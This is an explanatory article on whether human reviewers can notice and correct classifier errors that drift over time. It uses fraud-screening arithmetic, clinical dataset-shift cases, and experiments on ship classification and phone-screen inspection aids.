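# Can people catch and correct a classifier's errors when those errors change over time?

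## Drifting errors and what a reviewer of alerts can see

A classifier is a computer system that assigns each case to a category, such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Airports use classifiers on baggage images, hospitals on patient records, banks on card payments and online platforms on text. When a classifier raises a flag, or alert, a person called the reviewer often checks the case and can overrule the system.

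A classifier's errors in daily use can come to differ from those it made in testing. Error drift is a change over time in how often a classifier errs, which kind of error it makes, or which cases it gets wrong. An organisation that assigns a reviewer to a classifier usually expects that person to catch its mistakes, including new ones. Most experiments on whether people can do this either hold the system's accuracy constant or change its overall accuracy abruptly. Errors in working systems also drift in other ways, some of which are barely visible in the flags a reviewer sees.

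### From a score to a flag

Many classifiers compute a score for each case and flag the case if its score passes a threshold. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, four hours after a patient enters intensive care. With a threshold of 10%, the model would flag a patient whose estimated risk is 12% but not one at 8%.

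A classifier can miss a case it should have flagged, or raise a false alarm by flagging a case it should not have. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite, so whoever sets the threshold also chooses which error will be more common.

Prevalence is the share of all cases that truly belong to the category sought. The detection rate is the share of those cases that the classifier flags (medical papers call it sensitivity), and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other cases that it flags wrongly. For *N* cases with prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*:

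- true flags = *N* × *p* × *d*
- misses = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)
- false alarms = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, while reliability is the share of all outputs that are correct, including cases the classifier was right not to flag.

### Two changes that produce the same flags

Suppose a bank's classifier screens 100,000 card payments, of which 1% are fraudulent. It flags 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the honest payments. The reviewer receives 800 true flags and 1,980 false alarms, while 200 frauds pass without a flag. About seven in ten flags are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%, because honest payments outnumber frauds 99 to 1.

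Detection could then fall to 50%, perhaps because fraudsters have found a method that gets low scores. Or the classifier could work exactly as before while the prevalence of fraud falls to 0.625%.

| | Starting point | Detection falls to 50% | Prevalence falls to 0.625% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds among 100,000 payments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 625 |
| True flags | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 1,980 | about 1,988 |
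| Precision | 28.8% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| Misses | 200 | 500 | 125 |
| Reliability | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% |

Even a reviewer who judged every flag correctly could not tell whether the classifier had become weaker or the crime had become rarer. The flags in the two cases differ by only about eight false alarms, while the number of false alarms varies by chance from one batch of 100,000 payments to the next, with a standard deviation of about 44. The number of misses differs fourfold, but a reviewer who sees only flags cannot observe this.

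In these formulas, the number of false alarms is close to *N* × *f* when prevalence is low, so the flags give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. But the number of true flags depends on prevalence *p* and detection rate *d* only through their product. A fall in detection therefore leaves the same count as an equal proportional fall in prevalence, and a reviewer can't separate the two by studying the flagged payments more carefully. Someone has to look at unflagged payments too. An audit does this by checking a sample of cases against the best available answer, whether or not the classifier flagged them.

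Reliability is also a poor guide here. It drops by only 0.3 percentage points when misses rise from 200 to 500, because honest payments that the classifier doesn't flag make up most of the total.

The example simplifies real work by holding the false-alarm rate constant and considering only the number of flags, whereas a reviewer also reads what is in them. If the classifier catches a few instances of a new kind of fraud, the reviewer may suspect that others are getting through, but there is no such clue if it catches none.

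### What can change in the errors

The simplest drift is a change in the error rate. In the sepsis study, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a model trained on patients from 2008–2010 was applied to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, it produced one more miss and seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. Because the study compares two periods some years apart, it shows the size of the change but not how quickly it happened. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* (2025) lists changes in the patient population among the most significant unresolved technical challenges for diagnostic models.

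The mix of misses and false alarms can also change while the usual figures improve. Suppose the bank raises its threshold, so that detection falls from 80% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%. The reviewer now gets 600 true flags and 990 false alarms. Precision rises from 29% to 38%, reliability rises from 97.8% to 98.6%, and the queue shrinks by more than 40%. However, misses double from 200 to 400. The classifier would look better to the reviewer, and for some purposes it is better, but not for a bank that cares most about undetected fraud.

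The errors can also move from one group of cases to another while every total stays the same. Suppose that half of the 1,000 frauds happen online and half in shops, and that the classifier misses 100 of each. A new version then detects 95% of the online frauds and 65% of those in shops, so it misses 25 online and 175 in shops, still 200 in total. A reviewer who had learned to be careful with online purchases would now be focusing on the wrong group. *Artificial Intelligence in Photodynamic Therapy*, a review of AI in a light-activated medical treatment, warns that an updated clinical model may similarly correct one error and worsen the outcome for another group of patients.

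### Where the drift comes from

Machine learning researchers usually describe the sources of drift using *X*, the features of a case, such as the amount and place of a payment, and *Y*, the right answer. The joint distribution P(*X*,*Y*) equals P(*X*) × P(*Y*|*X*). This is how often each combination of features occurs, multiplied by how likely each answer is given those features. "Dataset shift" is the broad name for a change in this joint distribution. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any such change, while some other writers keep that term for a change in P(*Y*|*X*). Dataset shift is also different from error drift. If more of the arriving cases are easy, the data shift and the classifier makes fewer errors.

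One source of drift is a change in the cases that arrive. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of customers whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters keep to their methods. In this kind of drift, called covariate shift, the mix of payments changes, but a payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In prior-probability shift, the prevalence of fraud changes. When fraud becomes rarer, as it did at the bank, fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before, but a payment with a given score is less likely to be fraudulent.

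A harder case is concept drift in the narrow sense, where the relation between the features and the right answer changes. For example, fraudsters adopt a new method, or a medical sign comes to mean something else. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) note that older models of cardiovascular risk no longer gave accurate probabilities after cholesterol-lowering statins became widespread. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental comparison of methods for estimating how common a category is, calls concept drift the hardest type of shift because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in how features relate to answers.

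Concept drift also limits what automatic monitoring can detect. Software can compare this month's features with last month's without knowing the right answers, and *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) recommends this comparison as an early indicator when the answers come late or never. But *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a form of concept shift in which the distribution of the features stays the same, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

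Sometimes only the way people or machines record cases changes, while the cases and their meaning stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues collected several examples in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. Nestor and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance fell suddenly when the hospital switched its data-management software from CareVue to MetaVision, because the new software recorded even identical measurements slightly differently. After the researchers modified the data input, the model worked with both products. Ellis and colleagues (2020) examined insurance claims of more than 18 million adults around the time the United States moved to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes. In one out of six diagnostic categories, the recorded prevalence immediately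 rose or fell by more than 20%.

Payment rules can also change which patients receive a label. After the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, Gohil and colleagues (2016) found that recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among these patients fell. We would expect this pattern if hospitals had begun giving the label to milder cases. If so, the label would cover a different mix of patients in the new records than in the old records used to train a classifier.

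The last source of drift is the system itself. When a developer retrains the model or an administrator moves the threshold, errors change from one day to the next even though nothing outside the system has. A new classifier may also change the work around it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) points out that a new predictive algorithm may change clinical practice, and that the data it then receives will differ from its training data.

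### Correcting, noticing and explaining

It is easy to speak of "human oversight" as one job. With drifting errors the reviewer has three, and they call for different information.

To correct a classifier's error, a reviewer must see the case and have some evidence about it other than the score. Reviewers see flagged cases, so they can correct false alarms. They can correct a miss only if they have a reason to look at an unflagged case.

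To notice that the errors have changed, a reviewer has to compare flags over time. Among 100 flags from the bank's classifier, the reviewer would find about 29 frauds before detection fell and about 20 afterwards, though either count could vary by four or five by chance. A reviewer who kept a tally over several hundred flags could see the difference. Without a tally, they might correct every false alarm and never notice the change. Outcome feedback (learning the right answer after the decision) would help, but for a missed fraud it comes only when a cardholder disputes the charge, if at all.

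Reviewers often lack the knowledge needed to find out why the errors changed, such as whether a hospital has bought new scanners or a software update has redefined a variable. Finlayson and colleagues therefore ask clinicians to report mismatches between a model's predictions and their own judgement, and a governance committee to monitor inputs, outputs and accuracy. When a model's behaviour changes after a major software update, they recommend that people from several disciplines look for the root cause together. Their letter offers expert advice and does not test whether clinicians notice such mismatches.

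The main example from Finlayson and colleagues shows that people can notice a change in alerts without being able to explain it. In April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many of them. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the surge to dataset shift, saying that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) allows for that explanation but adds that even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff, and that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The nurses could see the number of alerts rise, but they could not tell from it how much of the rise came from the model and how much from sicker patients. A rise in missed cases would not have prompted the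 same complaints, because a missed case produces no alert.

### Trust, reliance and checking

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, the person's actual use of the output. People can trust a system without relying on it, for instance when operators lack the time to switch it on, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure how much people check the output.

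Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Drifting errors test what they call temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time. They cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust distinguishes between parts of a system. A reviewer needs something similar when errors move from online purchases to shops but the total stays the same.

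Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated two responses to alerts. Compliance means acting on a flag when one appears. Meyer's other term, reliance, means leaving a case unchecked because no flag appeared, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name. In the bank's figures, precision falls to about 20% both when detection weakens and when fraud becomes rarer, so the reviewer should treat flags the same way in both cases. How many unflagged payments to check should depend on the cause. With weaker detection, one unflagged payment in 195 is a fraud, compared with one in 486 at the start, so the reviewer should check more of them. With rarer fraud, the figure is one in 780, so the reviewer could check fewer.

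Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links it to competition between tasks for a person's attention. By this definition, a reviewer can become complacent without doing anything differently, because the error rate can rise. For example, checking one unflagged case in a hundred may be reasonable in January but too little by June if the classifier has started missing more cases.

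Drift and automation bias can also compound each other. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a usually reliable model that is given a kind of case outside its training data and confidently returns a low risk of cancer. A busy clinician accepts the result and stops considering alternatives. According to the article, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

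## Ship classification: whether estimates of an aid's accuracy follow its changes

The bank's reviewer could not judge the classifier well because the reviewer never learned the right answers to most cases. In three experiments by psychologists at the University of Western Australia, students classified ships with the help of an automated aid, saw the right answer after every case, and then estimated how reliable the aid was. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of the experiments, and a companion paper reports the other. All three examined abrupt changes in the aid's overall accuracy, which the students could discover only from experience.

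### The task and the changes

Each student looked at a sea chart on which small white circles stood for ships. The program highlighted one circle, and the student used a set of rules to assign that ship to one of six categories, such as cargo vessel, then rated their confidence in the choice. The aid's recommendation appeared after that, and the student could accept or reject it. The next screen showed the right answer beside the student's answer and the aid's. On the same screen, the student used a slider from 0 to 100% to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The program reset the slider to 50% each time.

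The aid was a classifier that recommended a category for every ship instead of flagging a few. Students therefore never had to decide whether to rely on the absence of a flag, and the aid's errors were not divided into misses and false alarms.

Eight groups of students worked with aids whose reliability followed these schedules:

| Experiment and group | Ships 1–40 | Ships 41–80 | Ships 81–120 | Ships 121–160 |
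|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, high start | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| First, low start | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Second, high start | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Second, low start | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Second, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Third, large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Third, medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Third, small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

The researchers fixed the number of errors in every block of eight or ten ships, so the aid's error rate followed the planned schedule without random variation. In the third experiment, they told students at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. They did not warn any group that the reliability would change.

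### How the estimates moved

On average, the students' estimates moved toward the true reliability after a change, but they lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The latest outcome also had a large effect, with students rating the aid higher just after it was right and lower just after it was wrong.

That habit was unhelpful with this aid. If an aid makes exactly one error in each block of ten ships, the rest of the block is free of errors once that error has happened, so a student had slightly more reason to trust the next recommendation after a mistake. The habit makes more sense when failures come in runs, for example after a sensor breaks or an attacker gets into the system, because a recent error is then a good sign that more will follow.

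Hutchinson and colleagues also found that students who had experienced low reliability gave lower estimates of the aid's accuracy when it later became highly reliable. After an organisation repairs a classifier, its reviewers may therefore continue to underrate it for some time.

### Estimates and decisions

Hutchinson and colleagues found that whether students accepted a recommendation depended on how their estimate of the aid's accuracy compared with their confidence in their own classification. For example, a student who gives the aid a 60% chance of being right and themselves 50% has reason to accept its advice. A student who gives the aid 80% and themselves 90% has reason to reject it, despite rating the aid higher than the first student does.

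Acceptance of an aid's advice is a poor test of whether a student has noticed a change in its accuracy, because accepting remains the better policy as long as the aid is more accurate than the student. A student who is right 70% of the time should keep accepting the advice if the aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, but not if it falls to 55%. In the experiments, students' estimates of the aid's accuracy and their acceptance rates also moved further apart after they had experienced low reliability, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

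*Automated decision aids* offers one explanation of how reliability affects decisions, using an evidence accumulation model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one option has enough. People mostly treated an aid of low reliability as an advisor and did not count its advice directly as evidence. With a highly reliable aid, they did count the advice directly, and the extent to which they did so correlated with their stated trust. The finding is about differences between levels of reliability and does not show how quickly people switch between these two ways of using advice.

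### A rule for learning from each outcome

The lag and the strong effect of the latest outcome both follow from a simple learning rule that psychologists use in many settings, called the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the outcome and the person's estimate. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the person adds to the estimate.

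Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and the estimate is 90%. One wrong recommendation lowers the estimate by 0.05 × 90, or 4.5 points, to 85.5%. One correct recommendation would raise it by only half a point.

Now suppose that the aid's reliability drops from 90% to 30%, as it did for the large-drop group. Each new case closes, on average, 5% of the remaining gap between the estimate and the new reliability. After *n* cases the expected estimate is

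30% + 60% × 0.95ⁿ

Since 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.13, the person's expected estimate after 40 cases is about 38%. That is still eight points too high when the experiment returns the aid's accuracy to 90%.

A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the estimate less steady. The last row of the table gives the standard deviation of the estimate when reliability stays at 90% and errors occur at random.

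| | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate 5 cases after the drop | 76% | 40% |
| Expected estimate 10 cases after the drop | 66% | 32% |
| Expected estimate 40 cases after the drop | 38% | 30% |
| Estimate after one error, starting from 90% | 85.5% | 63% |
| Random fluctuation while reliability stays at 90% | about 5 points | about 13 points |

With the higher learning rate, a person's estimate would almost catch up with the aid's new accuracy within ten cases. But it would also drop by 27 points after a single error from an aid whose accuracy had not changed. No single learning rate avoids both slow updating and overreaction, because an ordinary mistake looks the same as the first error of a breakdown.

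*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight. Under the delta rule, an error moves an estimate of 90% nine times as far as a success does, even if the person never expected the aid to be perfect, and over many cases the estimate still settles around the true value. A strong reaction to one error is therefore weak evidence of bias. An underestimate that persists long after the aid's reliability has stabilised would be better evidence, although in the ship task the slider started at 50%, which may also have pulled high ratings down.

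### Combining a fast and a slow learner

In 2024 Strickland and colleagues reanalysed the three experiments to see which learning process best matched each student's series of estimates. They used data from 240 students, after excluding 20 who seemed not to have engaged with the rating task. They compared seven accounts of learning with a baseline in which the estimate never changes.

One of the seven was a version of the delta rule with two learners. In it, a person keeps two estimates at once, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high rate. They normally report the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a difference that large suggests that the world has changed.

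In the large-drop group the average fitted values were 0.04 for the slow rate, 0.31 for the fast rate and 29 points for the threshold. With those values and a starting estimate of 90%, a short run of outcomes gives:

| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Aid wrong | 86% | 62% | 24 points | 86% |
| Aid wrong again | 83% | 43% | 40 points | 43% |
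| Aid right | 84% | 61% | 23 points | 84% |

The first error barely changes the reported estimate, and the second halves it. A correct recommendation then raises it again. A single delta rule cannot reproduce this pattern. When the researchers fitted one to the students' data, it understated the effect of the latest outcome, and when they raised the learning rate to match that effect, it no longer fitted the slower changes across blocks.

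The two-learner rule gave the best overall match in seven of the eight groups. The researchers scored each account on how well it fitted and penalized extra adjustable numbers, so the rule's better scores were not just due to flexibility. In the remaining group, which began at 55%, the rule came second, but it came first when the researchers left out one student with an unusual pattern of answers.

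Having two learners does not remove the lag, however. Suppose the aid's accuracy stays at 30% for a long time. The fast estimate reaches that level within about ten cases, while the slow one is still declining. After about 18 cases, the expected difference between the two falls below the threshold, and the person goes back to reporting the slow estimate, which is then near 59%. Based on these average values, the reported estimate can drop sharply soon after a failure and later rise even though the aid has not improved. Any one person's reported estimate would move more irregularly, because the fast estimate jumps with every outcome.

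Under the model, gradual drift would be even harder for such a person to notice, though the experiments did not test gradual changes. If reliability fell by 10 points over 1,000 cases, or 0.01 points per case, both learners would keep up with the decline, and their estimates would differ by only about 0.2 points on average, far below the threshold of 29. The person's estimate would stay roughly right, but they might never realise that anything had changed, because the rule stores only current estimates.

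### Other accounts of learning

The reanalysis also tested a running tally, in which every past case counts equally. After 40 cases at 90% and 40 at 30%, the tally is 60%. With 400 cases at 90% before the drop, it would be about 85%. A longer run of good experience therefore makes the tally respond more slowly to a failure, whereas under the delta rule the length of past experience makes no difference. The tally matched very few students, which is mildly encouraging for organisations whose reviewers have worked with a reliable system for years. But no student saw more than 160 cases, and people with long experience may learn differently.

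Some students' estimates fitted a rule of "if it ain't broke, don't fix it" better. Under this rule, a person keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then decides that a change has occurred and forms a new one from the cases since that change, so the estimate moves in steps. These students reacted little to the latest outcome but did adjust over the longer run.

Memory is another possible explanation. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which a person recalls earlier cases and blends their outcomes into an expectation. Recent and frequently repeated experiences are easier to recall, so they affect the expectation more. The researchers based the model on a search task in which people could ask for help from an automated assistant that was right 70%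 of the time, or from a human commander who was always right but took five seconds to answer. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability resembled the ratings people gave.

In the model of Lebiere and colleagues, people recall the cases most similar to the present one, so they could come to expect errors on only some kinds of case. The delta rule, as the 2024 reanalysis applied it, has a single estimate for all cases. If a bank's classifier began to miss fraud in shops instead of online, that estimate would stay the same. The ship experiments cannot show whether people would learn which kinds of case the aid gets wrong, because its errors were unrelated to the ships' features. The reanalysis did test some simpler memory models, in which a person draws on a single recalled case or on an average, and the two-learner rule outperformed them in most groups.

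### Students who did not seem to learn

An average can hide differences in how people learn. For 83% of the students, one account fitted clearly better than the rest. Depending on the group, the two versions of the delta rule together fitted best for 26% to 61% of these students, and the step-by-step rule for up to 37%.

The baseline without any learning was the best description of a sizeable minority. The article's text puts the share at 7–47% of clearly classified students, depending on the condition, although its breakdown by group includes one figure of 4%. In the third experiment the share varied with the size of the drop:

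| Aid's reliability during the drop | Clearly classified students best described as not learning |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 70% | 47% |

Each group had about 25 clearly classified students, so these percentages represent between one and about ten people and are only rough estimates. The pattern is still plausible, because a small, temporary drop in the aid's accuracy is harder to notice.

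Some of these students may have been paying attention. The researchers had told them that the aid was 90% reliable, and a student in the small-drop group who kept the slider near 90% throughout would have been right for 120 of the 160 ships and 20 points too high for the rest. The scoring method also favours the simplest account when changes in the ratings are hard to separate from noise. However, the researchers had already removed the students who seemed least engaged, so the share of people who fail to track an aid could be higher in an unselected group.

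### Errors that people do not see

The final screen in the ship task made every error plain. In other tasks, some errors are easy to overlook, and people may have seen much or little of what the system does. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varied people's exposure to a decision support system and how noticeable its errors were, and examined the sensitivity and calibration of their reliability estimates. Sensitivity is how closely estimates follow changes in true reliability, and calibration is how close they are to its actual level. The students in the ship task were sensitive to changes on average but poorly calibrated after them.

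The delta rule shows why the conspicuousness of errors could matter so much when they change over time. Suppose a person notices only half of an aid's errors and counts the rest as successes. An aid that is 70% reliable will then seem 85% reliable, and seeing more cases won't correct the estimate. If errors also become subtler as they become more common, the person may not notice the decline. For example, suppose the person notices all of an aid's errors when it is 90% reliable, but only a third of them once it has fallen to 70%. The aid will seem 90% reliable both times.

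People can fail to notice errors altogether. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that gave biased advice. At the end of the task, 93% of those who had been warned about possible errors said they had detected some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been warned. Among participants who had detected errors, the average estimate of the error rate was 24.4% with the warning and 20.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warning seems to have helped people notice that the AI made mistakes, but there is no clear evidence that it changed their estimates of how many. Participants gave these figures only once, so we cannot tell from them whether a warning helps people follow a change in the error rate.

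### What constant feedback leaves untested

In the ship experiments, students received outcome feedback and rated the aid's reliability after every case. They had no other task to attend to. Reviewers at work seldom have all these advantages. The results do not show whether people adapt once the feedback stops, or whether they would report a decline in reliability without being asked for a rating.

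Even full feedback would have helped little at the bank, where weaker detection lowered reliability by only 0.3 points. An estimate updated by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05 would fluctuate by about 2.3 points from chance alone, enough to hide the change.

If the reviewer learned the right answers only for flagged payments, the same rule would track precision instead. Precision fell by about nine points, while random fluctuation was about seven, so the reviewer might notice the drop but still couldn't tell whether detection had weakened or fraud had become rarer.

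## Phone-screen inspection: how large a silent decline must be before people report it

The students who classified ships had to rate the aid after every case, which reminded them that its accuracy might change. Reviewers at work usually have to report a change unprompted. Tan, Xu and Ma, industrial engineers at Tsinghua University, tested this situation in *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* (2026). In their experiment, 60 people worked with an aid that detected scratches on smartphone screens, and they pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data to find how large a decline had to be before people reported it.

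The aid's overall accuracy dropped by 5 or 10 points, less than any drop in the ship experiments. These changes were silent, meaning the aid gave no sign that anything had changed.

### The inspection task

Each participant completed 12 scenarios, one for every combination of three conditions. The aid's initial reliability was 75% or 90%. That reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. The aid's errors were either missed scratches or false alarms on clean screens.

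Each scenario began with a training phase in which the participant learned how reliable the aid was. This phase usually lasted 60 screens, with 40 more if needed. During the next 100 screens, the participant checked the aid's outputs and also watched for a lasting decline from the training level. They pressed a "Failure" button when they first concluded that a decline had occurred. In the four scenarios without a decline, any press was a false report.

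The participants therefore had to correct individual errors and notice a change in the error rate at the same time. Unlike the bank's reviewer, who sees only flagged payments, they could look at screens the aid had passed as clean, so they had a chance of seeing its misses.

The reanalysis measures the loss against the training level and counts trials from the start of monitoring, which suggests that reliability was already lower at the first monitored screen. However, the article does not give the trial on which the decline began. If it began later, participants had fewer than 100 cases of evidence, and any press before then was a false report. The article also does not mention outcome feedback. It describes participants as verifying the outputs themselves, so what they learned about each case may have depended on their eyesight and care.

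According to the reanalysis, the original experiment found that people reported larger declines earlier and more accurately. When the aid started at 90%, their reports were slower but more accurate than when it started at 75%. The reanalysis averages its figures over the scenarios with misses and those with false alarms, so they don't show whether one kind of decline was easier to notice.

### From button presses to a threshold

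For each scenario, Tan and colleagues recorded whether the participant had pressed the button by trial 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They then fitted a logistic model, in which the log-odds of a report rise in a straight line with the size of the loss. If *p* is the probability of a report, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance. At trial 100 the fitted lines were:

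- from a 75% start: log-odds of a report = −0.788 + 0.312 × loss
- from a 90% start: log-odds of a report = −2.359 + 0.514 × loss

The researchers defined the detection threshold as the size of decline that people are as likely to report as not. For a decline starting from 75%, the threshold is 0.788 / 0.312, or about 2.5 points. For a decline starting from 90%, it is about 4.6 points.

| Trials monitored | Threshold from a 75% start | Threshold from a 90% start |
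|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The thresholds for 20 trials are extrapolations, since no aid in the experiment lost more than 10 points. The difference between the two starting levels was statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials. Even there, the confidence intervals may be too narrow, because the model used each of the 720 scenarios five times, and a participant who had pressed by trial 40 also counted as having pressed by trial 60. The model accounted for differences between participants but not for this repetition within a scenario.

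### Does a reliable aid make people worse at noticing decline?

Tan and colleagues say that the 90% condition was not worse overall, and the fitted lines support this. The last row of the table is therefore not enough to conclude that a good aid makes people less watchful. They do suggest a way this could happen, in which high early reliability creates a strong expectation and people dismiss the first extra errors as random fluctuation.

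The trouble with the threshold is that it falls whenever people press the button more often, including when nothing has changed. Someone who pressed it at random in half of all scenarios would have a threshold of zero and no ability to detect anything. To judge detection, we also need the false reports, which the fitted lines give when the loss is zero. These are the probabilities that a typical participant had reported a decline by trial 100:

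| | No loss | Loss of 5 points | Loss of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a 75% start | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| From a 90% start | 9% | 55% | 94% |

With the less reliable aid, the typical participant was more likely to report a 5-point loss, but also more than three times as likely to report a loss that had not happened. For a 10-point loss, the typical participant did slightly better in both respects with the aid that started at 90%.

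Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how readily they say "yes". The threshold for reporting a decline depends on both. One way to separate them is to calculate how large a loss makes the odds of a report ten times what they are with a steady aid. The loss required is 7.4 points when the aid starts at 75% reliability and only 4.5 when it starts at 90%, which reverses the order of the thresholds. High initial reliability made people less ready to report a decline, but their reports better distinguished a real decline from none.

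Suppose that one aid in ten has lost 10 points and the other nine are steady. With these probabilities, a report about an aid that started at 75% would be correct 24% of the time, compared with 55% for an aid that started at 90%. Precision falls when real declines are rare, as it does for the bank's flags when fraud is rare.

The experiment's design may have encouraged false reports. Reliability fell in eight of every twelve scenarios, so a participant who pressed the button in every scenario would have been right in two-thirds of them. Few workplaces have declines that often, and people who expect fewer declines would probably press the button less.

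The probabilities in the table are for a participant of average readiness to report. From a 75% start with no loss, a participant one standard deviation readier than average had about a 75% chance of making a false report, compared with about 6% for a participant one standard deviation less ready. The model's average across participants is roughly 38% false reports from a 75% start and 18% from a 90% start. If an organisation has only one reviewer per classifier, the reports may therefore reflect that reviewer's readiness to report as much as the classifier's performance.

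### How much evidence the cases contain

A person can miss a decline through inattention, or because the cases they have seen don't yet contain enough evidence. To separate the two, we can imagine an ideal observer who knows the correct answer to every case, remembers every case, and knows the only two rates possible. For example, the observer might know that the aid either is still 90% reliable or has been 80% reliable since monitoring began.

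The observer keeps a running tally of the odds that the aid has declined, starting at 1 to 1. An error has a probability of 20% if the aid has declined and 10% if it has not, so each error doubles the odds. A correct output has a probability of 80% in one case and 90% in the other, so each one multiplies the odds by 80/90, or about 0.89. If the aid really has declined, the average change in the natural logarithm of the odds per case is

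0.2 × ln(0.20/0.10) + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.0444

Odds of 20 to 1, equivalent to 95% confidence, have a logarithm of about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0444 gives about 67 cases before the evidence reaches that level on average. The same calculation for the other declines in the experiment gives:

| Change in reliability | Each error multiplies the odds by | Expected cases for 20-to-1 evidence | Chance that the odds are at least 20 to 1 after 100 cases |
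|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 2.0 | 67 | 64% |
| 90% to 85% | 1.5 | 245 | 16% |
| 75% to 65% | 1.4 | 121 | 37% |
| 75% to 70% | 1.2 | 468 | 2% |

A 10-point loss in accuracy doubles the errors of an aid that starts at 90% but raises those of an aid that starts at 75% by only 40%, so the loss is easier to detect from the higher start. This alone could explain why participants were better at telling real declines from steady performance when the aid started at 90%, even if their attention and trust were the same at both levels.

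Small declines are much harder to detect than large ones because the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the decline. Halving the decline almost quadruples the number of cases, and detecting a fall from 90% to 89% would take about 5,500.

Gradual drift is even harder to detect. If the aid's reliability slid evenly from 90% to 80% over 100 cases, an ideal observer who knew the exact schedule would typically reach odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of a decline by the end. If reliability dropped abruptly to 80% at the start, the typical odds would be about 85 to 1. The slide provides about a third as much evidence on a logarithmic scale because the aid stays close to its old reliability for much of the period.

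### Failures that the data explain

By this standard, missing a 5-point decline in the phone-screen task was not a sign of carelessness, because even an observer with perfect information would usually lack 20-to-1 evidence of the decline after 100 cases. A typical participant reported 68% of 5-point declines from a 75% start, but only by accepting much weaker evidence, which also led to false reports.

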